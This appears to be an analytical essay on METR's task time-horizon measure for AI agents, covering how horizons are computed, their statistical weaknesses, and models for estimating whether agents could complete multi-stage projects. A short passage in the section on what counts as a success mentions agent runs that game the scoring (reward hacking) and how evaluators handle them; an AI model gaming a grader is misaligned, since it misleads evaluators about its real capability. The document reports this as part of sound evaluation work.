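# Whether task time-horizon benchmarks can predict the automation of whole projects

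## What a time horizon measures and what counts as a project

A time horizon measures an AI agent's ability by how long the tasks it can do take a person. An agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands, read the results and keep going over many steps. If an agent has a time horizon of eight hours, it should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 and has since plotted the horizons of successive models against their release dates. The horizons rise exponentially, and forecasters extrapolate the trend to tasks that take a person weeks or months.

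Suppose the trend in time horizons continues and agents become able to finish tasks that would take a person a week. Whether they could then complete a project that takes a week or a month depends on what METR accepts as a task and whose working hours it uses to measure task length. This section therefore starts with how METR calculates a time horizon.

### From timed tasks to one number

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 97 come from HCAST, a benchmark of software tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours. The last seven, from the RE-Bench benchmark, are machine learning research problems that take eight hours each. One nine-minute task is to find a bug in the input files of a molecular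 simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster without breaking any of its functions.

METR first times people on the tasks. It hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and paid them bonuses for success and speed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. If two people need one hour and four hours, the task counts as two hours long, whereas an ordinary average would give two and a half. RE-Bench instead fixes the time at eight hours and sets the pass mark at the average score of people who worked for between seven and nine hours.

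The calculation leaves out failed human attempts. When ErnestScribbler (2026) included them in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the models' horizons rose by 28 to 47%. Some tasks have no usable human timing. For 29% of the 228 tasks in the enlarged suite that METR adopted later, the human time is an expert's estimate, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026) in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

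Then the agent tries each task several times: about eight in the 2025 paper, six in the current procedure, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes. A program marks each run as a success or a failure, and METR's staff look through suspicious runs for cases where the agent gamed the scoring. What remains is a table of human times and success rates, to which METR fits a logistic curve:

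p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ H − log₂ t)))

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds, t is the time the task takes a human, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and H is the time horizon. When t equals H, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so H is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than the length at which they succeed 50% of the time, which puts b at roughly 0.6. If an agent has a horizon of eight hours, or one working day, then for a two-hour task log₂ 8 − log₂ 2 = 2, and its chance of success on the fitted curve is p = 1/(1 + exp(−1.2)), or about 77%. For a 32-hour task, or four working days, the difference is −2 and p is about 23%.

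METR explains that a 50% time horizon means something between the agent being able to do half of the tasks of that length and having an even chance at each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the uncertainty about whether the agent will succeed is therefore about which kind of task it has been given, and running it again doesn't help with the tasks it always fails.

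*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that announced METR's result, justifies using human time as the measure by saying that agents seem to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with single steps. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, the METR researcher David Rein similarly said that the measure is meant to capture something like the number of actions a task requires. The host, Daniel Filan, made the good objection that someone who can solve a simple differential equation may do it as quickly as someone who can multiply works out 67 times 34, yet the equation is surely harder. Rein answered that METR wants to factor expertise out. Other benchmarks already test it, and models that could solve olympiad problems were still failing at simple tasks.

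That answer is fair, but the scale still depends on the empirical assumption that longer tasks are also harder for AI. This mostly holds on METR's own tasks. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 AI systems and found that difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises.

### What METR accepts as a task

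A task in METR's sense is self-contained, meaning that its instructions and accompanying files hold what the solver needs. It has a clear specification, and a program can score the result. It must also be a single, connected piece of work. METR counts solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide up the problems and finish within an hour. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed.

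METR's rule against divisible work is a good one, because without it anyone could produce a month-long horizon by combining short tasks. But the rule fits month-long projects awkwardly. People can divide such a project, and usually do, but its parts depend on one another, so whoever takes one part needs results, decisions or timing from the others. The task suite contains very little work of this kind. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that none of their tasks involves other agents, that the surroundings seldom change unless the solver changes them, and that few tasks penalize a single mistake.

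### Whose hours the scale counts

METR's human baseline is low-context, meaning that it measures how long a task takes skilled people who do not know the codebase or the organisation. Kwa and colleagues define context as knowledge that experienced employees use but that is missing from the task description and that most outside experts lack. For example, the maintainer of a software package remembers earlier bugs and can guess where the new one is, and also knows whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair.

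To see how much time this knowledge saves, METR gave five real issues from one of its own code repositories to both the maintainers and outside contractors. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One issue, an error about a missing file, took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's solution still needed changes before anyone could merge it. Three AI models then tried the same issues. The models' results were consistent with the contractors' times and worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted.

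The exact ratio deserves little trust because it comes from only five issues in one repository. The direction is plausible, though, and the consequence is large. At those ratios, eight hours on METR's scale would correspond to between 27 minutes and a little over an hour and a half of a maintainer's time. METR advises reading a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelance contractor. A manager who multiplies the hours on the team's timesheets by the success rates on the curve is treating experienced employees' hours as if they were a newcomer's.

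METR's January 2026 note on the limits of the measure describes a time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. It is not the length of time an agent can work unattended, although people often read it that way. When agents succeed, they usually need a fraction of the human time, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon may finish an eight-hour task in a few hours. An agent may also run for three days on a task that would take a person an afternoon.

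### Tasks and projects

A task is a self-contained unit of work with a stated goal and a way to judge success. A project is a set of interdependent tasks that serve one outcome, which someone must accept. The tasks may change as the work proceeds.

In the trading software task, for example, METR gives the agent the program and tells it to make the program thirty times faster while keeping every function. In a firm, the same work might begin with a complaint that the overnight tests finish too late. Someone then has to find out which tests matter and whether the program is causing the delay. Another team may control the graphics processors. The traders have to say how large a rounding difference they can accept, and they may ask for a different test halfway through. The coding may still take eight hours, but the firm also has to do this glue work, which a project requires but its task list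 omits.

Project automation means that an agent does all the work of a project, and humans only give the aim and accept the result. If the agent writes all the code but an employee follows up with traders and another team, the firm has automated only a task within the project, though that may still be worth a great deal of money.

### Three claims about horizons

People use the same chart of time horizons to claim that one model is better than another, that a model will succeed at a given task at work, and that agents will soon automate projects. The chart supports some of these claims much better than others.

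Time horizons are most reliable for ranking models. An agent that completes longer tasks than its predecessor across a varied suite is very probably more capable, at least at software. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmark scores can rank models without showing how many times better one is than another, because a small difference in score may reflect a large difference in capability, or the reverse. METR tries to solve this problem by using human time as the unit, but in its January 2026 note it warns against drawing conclusions from a 10 or 20% gap between two models.

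A time horizon can predict success on a single task at work only if the task resembles those in the suite. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when it applied the method to visual computer use, where agents have to navigate a screen. Even within software, OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a job and a model's success at it on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance jobs, though price should track the hours involved. The reason is unclear. Agents also do worse on messier tasks. A 50% success rate may be useless to an employer, since some work is worth handing to an agent only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time.

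Many readers take the chart to show project automation. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people share it with the suggestion, often explicit, that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) made a narrower forecast, about software tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours. In the first version of their paper, titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the leading model had a horizon of about 50 minutes and the trend reached one month between late 2028 and early 2031.

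The current version starts from OpenAI's o3, which had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Reaching 167 hours would require a 91-fold increase, or six and a half doublings. Kwa and colleagues estimate that the best models' horizon doubles every 207 days, so this would take a little under four years. Their central estimate was mid-2029, somewhat later than this calculation suggests because o3 was above the trend line. The introduction gives a range from mid-2028 to mid-2031, while the discussion gives one that ends in mid-2030, with early 2027 possible if the faster pace of 2024 and 2025 continued. METR warned in May 2026 that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities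 are improving rapidly* (2026), added far longer tasks and found some capabilities still growing exponentially.

Kwa and colleagues chose a month partly because new employees begin to finish onboarding and generate value at around that point. They suggest that an AI with a one-month horizon "could be capable of acquiring context like a human employee". If so, the low-context baseline will matter less as horizons grow, because the agent will learn the organisation as a new colleague does. But this is a conjecture, and their tasks require little context by design, so an agent could reach a long time horizon on them without ever having to find out what a colleague wanted.

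METR's January 2026 note stands by the slope of the trend and its extrapolation to a one-month horizon in 2030, but is much more cautious about what a horizon of months or years would mean. It argues that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will then take more human labour to fix. Every task in the suite is also self-contained, whereas most months-long human work requires collaboration. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace a person on a three-year project with a manager giving the usual feedback, or that it can do the project entirely alone. The note concedes that there is no right answer, since no task in the suite has the agent going back and forth with a human.

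## How to read a reported time horizon

The public usually sees a time horizon as a single figure, such as "12 hours" for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The figure depends on a particular set of tasks, a scoring rule and a fitted curve, and changing any of these can change it substantially. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's original suite. When METR switched to a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in early 2026, the same model's horizon rose to 3 hours and 34 minutes, while the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%. Anyone who compares figures from the two suites may therefore mistake a change of tasks for progress.

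### The ceiling of the task suite

None of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 takes a person longer than 30 hours. METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but had human timings for only five of them and used estimates for the rest.

Adding more long tasks narrowed the confidence interval. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the 95% interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times on the new suite, where the central estimate was 5 hours and 20 minutes and the interval ran from just under three hours to about twelve. The interval was wide again for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, counted 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours in the data.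 Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

The interval widens when the suite has few tasks that the model mostly fails, because METR needs such tasks to locate the point where success falls to 50%. METR calculates the interval with a bootstrap. It repeatedly draws task families, tasks and attempts at random from its own data, with repeats allowed, and refits the curve each time to see how much the horizon varies. Opus 4.6 mostly failed only a few tasks, so some draws contain hardly any of them, and the curve then crosses 50% far beyond the longest task in the suite. The upper bound of 66 hours is more than twice the length of any task METR gave the model.

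Running the model more often on the same tasks would not make the estimate much more precise. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if repeated runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs by one model on one task would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure is 83%. The precision of a long horizon therefore depends mainly on how many different long tasks the suite contains.

The warning about horizons above 16 hours dates from 8 May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. A reader can't treat a model at 40 hours as twice as capable as one at 20, because both have reached the end of the scale. The journalist Timothy B. Lee had already suggested that the chart "might be obsolete soon" in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

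An unreliable time horizon can still be informative. Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally, but abandoned an earlier forecast because of the score of 14 out of 19. That forecast, made less than two months before, was that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours. Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours on software tasks like METR's, if anyone could measure a horizon that long.

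### The longer suite of November 2026

Reported horizons passed the old ceiling once METR added longer tasks on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon of the best models doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models still fall short of people on work that calls for judgment.

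A naive extrapolation from these figures reaches five working weeks in the summer of 2027. Going from 40 hours to 200 takes 2.3 doublings, or a little over eight months at that pace, counting from November 2026. But "about a week" is a rounded figure from a news report, and the calculation assumes that the time horizon will keep doubling at the same rate beyond 40 hours.

It also matters whether a task's listed length of 100 or 200 hours was timed or estimated. Timing several professionals on such a task means paying each of them for weeks, so benchmark developers are strongly tempted to estimate instead. Kinniment and colleagues have an appendix on difficulty estimation and baselining, which a forecaster should read before using the headline figure. For the older suite, METR calculated in a March 2026 note on its modelling choices that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a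 factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four. A task estimated at 16 hours could therefore plausibly take four.

These errors inflate the horizons of the best models, because the tasks with the longest listed times are disproportionately those whose times were overestimated, just as the top scorers in a noisy exam tend to have been lucky. METR tried to undo the effect by adding more noise to the task lengths, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The result suggests that correcting for the noise would lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though any reduction from 0 to 60% remains possible. A cruder test, which treats every task above eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowers recent horizons by only 10 to 15%.

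### What counts as a success

METR says that when its checks find a run that may have gamed the scoring (reward hacking), several reviewers decide whether to change the score. The decision isn't always obvious. An evaluator could count a run that cheated as a failure, because the agent did not do what the task asked, or drop it, because it doesn't show whether the agent could have done the task honestly. Counting it as a success would instead measure how often the agent gets a passing score by any means.

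Near the ceiling, a choice of this kind can change the result a great deal, because so few tasks determine it. METR's comparison of public and private tasks is an example. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five of its RE-Bench tasks, and a company could in principle train on the public tasks despite METR's request not to. When METR removed them, most models' horizons moved by 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours and 59 minutes to 7 hours and 11 minutes.

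Almost all of that drop came from RE-Bench. Opus 4.5 had never succeeded on one of its tasks, and Opus 4.6 always did. On two others, the success rate rose from 25% to 100% and from 25% to 86%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate, since Opus 4.6 is particularly good at this sort of optimisation problem in general. Even if the scores are legitimate, the measure can mislead, because a company that concentrated on optimisation would get a much longer horizon without any comparable improvement in the rest of software engineering.

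Critics have long complained that the data are thin. One commenter on the LessWrong post *how to game the metr plot* cited an interval for Opus 4.5 of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes and said there was not enough data for reliable conclusions. That is close to right for a single model's horizon. Another comment there supports the trend, on the grounds that many different curves fit the data about as well as METR's and still show horizons growing exponentially.

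The software around the model has a smaller effect. METR ran five models on the same tasks with its old and new evaluation software. The horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes with the old software to 78 with the new, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164. The difference was significant only for o3 and GPT-4o, which both did better with the old software. A gap of this size between two models tested by different evaluators is therefore not good evidence that one model is more capable.

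### What the curve assumes

Failing very short tasks can raise a model's reported time horizon. METR's logistic curve predicts almost certain success on these tasks, but even strong models occasionally fail one. These failures make the whole fitted curve shallower, which moves the 50% crossing towards longer tasks. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the hypothetical model was strictly better than the real one.

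A mistake in METR's analysis had a similar effect. The fit included a penalty on steep curves until 3 March 2026, and removing it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Using other defensible curves would lower them by up to 35%. The 80% horizon is even more sensitive. The curve has only two parameters, so better results on very hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon, as METR (2026) explains.

Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, question a more basic assumption, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They use item-response theory, which educational testers developed to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of answers. In their model, the chance p that an AI of ability a completes a task of difficulty d satisfies

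log(p / (1 − p)) = a − βd

where β is the same for every AI. The average difficulty of tasks of a given human length follows a spline, a smooth curve that can bend wherever the data require it, so long as it never goes down. Individual tasks and families of similar tasks can be harder or easier than this average.

Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so the spline is nearly flat there. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. When Nguyen and Fithian held out some task families and predicted the results on them, their model did better than the logistic baseline on all twelve of their measures. Most of the gain was for AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and the model's estimates for some of those horizons fell outside METR's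 original confidence intervals.

The flat stretch is well below today's horizons, so it matters mainly as a warning about longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why the roughly straight line should continue at those lengths. A suite that ends at 30 hours can't show whether it does. If difficulty hardly rises between 40 and 200 hours, perhaps because a long task is mostly more of the same work, horizons could jump across that range with little improvement in the models. If difficulty rises steeply, horizons could stall even as the models improve.

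Their analysis also gives a reason to trust METR's chart as a ranking. When they plotted the estimated abilities without converting them into human time, the rescaled points almost matched METR's horizons. The chart may work better as an index of general software ability than as a measurement in hours.

### Growth rates and levels

Many errors in a reported horizon don't change its growth rate. If METR's contractors were slow, and every task really took half the stated time, every model's horizon would be twice as long as it should be. On METR's logarithmic chart, all the points would be one doubling too high, but the line through them would have the same slope.

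ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis supports this. METR treats each human time as exact, but the reanalysis includes the uncertainty in those times when estimating the horizons and the doubling time. This widens the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis.

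Errors that grow with task length do not cancel in this way. Overestimating the length of long tasks, as METR describes, inflates the newest models' time horizons most and makes growth look too fast. METR may also have given harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look too short and growth look too slow. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

A larger uncertainty comes from the choice of starting year. METR reports these doubling times:

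| Models included | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

For the 2019 row, METR kept its original estimates for the oldest models because it had not run them on the new tasks. Across the rows, the pace ranges from somewhat less than two doublings a year to about four. The November update's doubling time of 3.6 months, about 110 days, falls between the 2023 and 2024 rows for the newer suite. Past data cannot show which pace will hold. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable growth curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 results, and they give very different forecasts even though they fit the past data equally well.

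Whether a project forecast needs the level or the growth rate depends on how far ahead it looks. If T is the length of task that interests the forecaster, H the current horizon and D the doubling time, then

time until the horizon reaches T = D × log₂(T / H)

With a current horizon (H) of 40 hours and a doubling time (D) of 3.6 months, a horizon of 200 hours is 8.4 months away. If H is wrong by a factor of 2.3, that date moves 4.3 months earlier or later. A 10% error in D moves it by less than a month, but using the long-run doubling time of about 6.5 months puts it 15 months away. A horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year, is 20 months away at the faster pace and 37 at the slower one. The same error in H still moves the date by only 4.3 months at the faster pace, so distant forecasts depend mostly on the growth rate.

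A manager deciding whether to give an agent a piece of work next month needs to know the level of the agent's time horizon. The growth rate is more reliable, but it doesn't help with that decision. On a success curve of the usual steepness, an agent with a true horizon of 40 hours has a 50% chance of completing a typical 40-hour task from the suite. The chance falls to 33% if the true horizon is 2.3 times shorter and rises to 67% if it is 2.3 times longer.

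### A short checklist

Before using a reported horizon in a forecast, look up:

- the suite and version, and whether every figure in the comparison comes from the same one;
- the length of the longest tasks, and how many tasks the model still fails;
- how many of the long tasks people completed under timed conditions;
- the confidence interval, and whether its upper end lies beyond the longest task;
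- how the evaluators scored runs with suspected cheating, and what the horizon would be under another rule;
- for a doubling time, the first year of the trend and any prominent models missing from it. In May 2026, for instance, METR had no horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

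## How to work out the odds for a chain of tasks

Forecasting a project requires combining an agent's chances of success on many tasks, and the result depends heavily on the method. The example in this section still assumes a horizon of 40 hours, and the project would take a person 200 hours, or five working weeks.

### A constant rate of failure

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest model. It assumes that the agent runs the same risk of failure in every hour of human working time. If that risk is λ per hour, the chance of getting through t hours without failing is e^(−λt). The horizon H is the length at which this chance is one half, so λ = ln 2 / H, and

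chance of success = 2^(−t/H)

H works like a half-life. Each extra 40 hours of work halves the agent's chance of success, so after 200 hours, or five halvings, the chance is 1 in 32, about 3%. Ord uses the same reasoning to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

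Ord reasons that a task consists of many steps, and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. Dividing the work more finely doesn't change the odds, so an hour-long task is exactly as hard as six ten-minute tasks in a row if all six must succeed.

Turning the formula round gives the longest task that the agent can complete with any required probability p:

t = H × log₂(1/p)

For 80% reliability this is 0.32 H, or about a third of the horizon. For 90% it is about a seventh, and for 99% about a seventieth. The agent with a 40-hour horizon could do 13-hour tasks at 80% reliability, 6-hour tasks at 90% and 35-minute tasks at 99%.

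Assuming that horizons double every seven months, Ord calculated that the 80% horizon reaches any given length about a year after the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about four years after. With the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, these delays shrink to about 6 and 22 months. Both calculations assume that horizons at every success rate grow at the same pace. This holds well for 80%, since Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 204 days for the 80% horizon and 207 days for the 50% horizon. Nobody has checked it for 99%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

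### Curves that fall more slowly

For the same 50% horizon, METR's logistic curve gives lower odds of success than Ord's curve on short tasks and higher odds on long ones. Kwa and colleagues measured 80% horizons that were a sixth to a quarter as long as the 50% horizons, while Ord's constant failure rate predicts about a third. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's (2026) adjusted figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon.

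Ord gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026). What changed Ord's mind was a reanalysis of METR's data with the Weibull curve, which adds a second parameter, k, to the formula:

chance of success = 2^(−(t/H)^k)

The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. The estimate of k was below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6. The table compares the three curves for a horizon of 40 hours, using the earlier b of 0.6 for the steepness of METR's curve.

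| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Chance at 200 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 13 hours | 35 minutes | 3% |
| METR's logistic curve | 8 hours | 12 minutes | 20% |
| Weibull curve, k = 0.6 | 6 hours | 2 minutes | 16% |

Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain" because the logistic and Weibull curves fit METR's data about equally well. At 200 hours, the two curves give nearly the same chance of success, which is several times higher than the constant rate gives.

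The chance may be higher because an agent that gets through the first week has already done the hard part. Ord's first paper reports a similar pattern in people. Humans succeeded on about half of METR's 90-minute tasks, so a constant failure rate predicts about 6% success at 12 hours, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Perhaps people are better at fixing their own mistakes.

But a curve can also have a long tail just because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose our agent has a half-life of 20 hours on half of all tasks and 96 hours on the other half. At 40 hours, its chances of success are 25% and 75%, which average 50%. At 200 hours, they are 0.1% and 24%, which average 12%. That average is four times what Ord's formula gives, even though the failure rate is constant within each task, because some tasks are easy from start to finish.

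In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that this problem is general. Whenever the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates can produce METR's curve exactly. So can a mixture in which every task gets riskier as it goes on. More data on single runs can't separate these explanations, but repeated runs of the same task can help. On METR's original suite, Zhao found evidence against a constant or falling failure rate for all five leading models. On the newer suite, the evidence disappears when the analysis includes only tasks that people completed under timed conditions. The method also needs assumptions that can't be checked against the data, for example that task difficulty varies in the same way at every length.

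A more direct approach is to give agents the same kind of task at several lengths. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) did this in 10,664 runs on computer-generated tasks. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the best-fitting curve was geometric, meaning a constant chance of failure at each step. In the rest, success stayed nearly perfect up to some critical length and then collapsed. The results favour Ord's original model, though the tasks were much simpler than a software project.

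For a 200-hour project that hasn't been split up, a forecaster could reasonably use a chance of success anywhere from 3 to 20%. The low end suits a project in which the difficulty of each part is independent of the others, and the high end suits one that is about equally difficult throughout. The 20% figure also assumes that METR's curve holds at lengths where few tasks have tested it.

### Splitting the project into stages

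Few managers would leave an agent alone with five weeks of work. They would divide it into stages, check each result and have the agent redo what failed. If a project has n stages, the agent completes a stage with probability p per attempt and may try each stage a times, then

chance of success = [1 − (1 − p)^a]^n

provided the attempts are independent and the checks are perfect. Five stages of 40 hours have a p of one half each. With three attempts, the chance of completing a stage is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, and the chance of completing all five is 51%.

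Most of the improvement from 3% comes from the checks between stages. If the agent instead made three attempts at the whole project, with a check only at the end, it would have a 9% chance of at least one success, because each failure would mean redoing the stages that had gone well. Splitting the project into five stages without checks leaves the chance at 3% if the failure rate is constant, and lowers it if the agent becomes more reliable as it goes, because each stage is a fresh start.

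The calculation so far leaves out handoffs. Suppose each stage needs two, because someone has to brief the agent and someone has to fit the result into the rest of the project. If each of the ten handoffs succeeds 95% of the time, all ten succeed 60% of the time, and the project's chance of success falls from 51% to 31%. The 95% is a placeholder, since coordination is much harder in some projects than in others.

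We can use these assumptions to work out how finely to split the project. The table keeps three attempts per stage and two handoffs for each.

| Stages | Hours per stage | Chance with perfect handoffs | Chance with 95% handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 9% | 8% |
| 2 | 100 | 20% | 16% |
| 5 | 40 | 51% | 31% |
| 10 | 20 | 78% | 28% |
| 20 | 10 | 92% | 12% |

If handoffs never fail, splitting a project into smaller stages always improves the chance of finishing it. If each handoff succeeds 95% of the time, the best number of stages is six or seven, and twenty stages do little better than one. At 99%, ten stages give a 63% chance of finishing and five give only 46%, so more reliable handoffs make it worthwhile to split the project into more stages.

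Splitting a project into stages makes it easier when a check between stages can catch failures, finished stages don't need to be redone, and a short brief is enough for whoever does the next stage. File format converters often split this way, because a developer can use sample files to test the code that reads one format separately from the code that writes the other. Splitting makes a project harder when the difficulty lies in how the parts fit together. In METR's debugging example, a fresh agent with a one-page summary may repeat half of the work. Sometimes no check between stages is possible, because nobody can tell whether the first stage was right until the last one is running.

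### When retries fail together

The figure of 51% assumes that the result of each attempt is independent of earlier ones, which the data contradict. Suppose our agent's stages divide as GPT-5's tasks did, so that it always completes a third of them, always fails a third, and succeeds half the time on the rest. Its chance of completing a stage in a single attempt is still 50%. But its chance of completing a stage within three attempts is now 1/3 + 1/3 × 0.875, or 62.5%, rather than 87.5%, and its chance of completing all five stages is 10%. Unlimited attempts would raise this only to 13%, the chance that none of the five stages is one it always fails.

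METR's data also show that, across models, agents repeat both their successes and their failures more often than independence would imply. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard and runs were independent, an agent would need an 84% chance of success on a single run to have an even chance of four successes in a row. On METR's curve, the 84% horizon is about seven times shorter than the 50% horizon. Zhao cites Alfredo Agustín Merlet Echavarría's finding that the horizon for four successes in a row is only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Nguyen and Fithian's finding that 83% of run sets were all successes or all failures is further evidence.

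Correlation between stages has the opposite effect. If all five stages are of the same kind, the whole project falls into one of the three groups, and the chance of success with three attempts per stage returns to 50%. A third of such projects always succeed, and the mixed third succeed about half the time. A company that has seen an agent complete one project of a certain kind can therefore be fairly optimistic about the next, much more than the average odds would justify. But when an agent has failed the same stage three times, it makes more sense to change the model, the instructions or the division of the work than to try a fourth time.

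The checks also have to work, because the next stage builds on any faulty result they miss. Suppose the check never rejects good work but misses one failure in five. Each attempt then succeeds with probability 0.5, fails and is caught with probability 0.4, and fails unnoticed with probability 0.1. Over three attempts, the chance that a stage ends with a correct result is 0.5 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.4²), or 78%. The chance that all five stages do is 29%. With no working check, it goes back to 3%, however many attempts the manager allows.

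The calculations so far assume that the 40-hour figure is correct, so the next table also applies ErnestScribbler's possible error, a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

| Assumption changed | Five stages, three attempts | With ten 95% handoffs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 31% |
| Checks miss one failure in five | 29% | 17% |
| A third of stages always fail, a third always succeed | 10% | 6% |
| True horizon is 17 hours | 3% | 2% |
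| True horizon is 92 hours | 91% | 55% |

The range is too wide for the single figure of 31% to be much use as a forecast. The calculation is more useful for deciding what to measure first, which here would be the agent's success rate on a few real stages of the project. Several attempts at each stage would show both how high that rate is and how strongly the outcomes are correlated.

### Work outside software

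METR's steep curve may also be specific to its tasks. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. Its preliminary results cover over 3,000 of the wider project's more than 10,000 tasks and draw on 17,000 evaluations. The researchers kept only tasks where GPT-4 judged that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They wrote concrete examples of each task and had people with experience in the job score the models' answers from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more means a manager would accept the answer without edits as at least minimally sufficient.

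Success fell slowly as tasks got longer. Starting from the average acceptance rate of 60%, a tenfold increase in task length lowered it to about 52%, compared with about 17% on METR's curve. On the O*NET slope, our agent, which has a 50% chance of success at 40 hours, would still have a 45% chance at 200 hours. In about a quarter of job families, success clearly declined with length, by 6 to 23 percentage points for a tenfold increase. In the others, the researchers could not distinguish the slope from zero.

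Mertens and colleagues offer serial dependence as one possible explanation, and stress that there may be others. In their model, the slope reflects how many steps in a task depend on earlier steps. A ten-hour job of writing ten letters to different clients is hardly more difficult than writing one, because a weak letter doesn't spoil the next. But when a ten-hour job involves tracing a fault through a system, each step relies on the one before, so the chance of success falls quickly. METR excludes divisible jobs like the letters from its suite, which may be part of the reason its curve is so much steeper.

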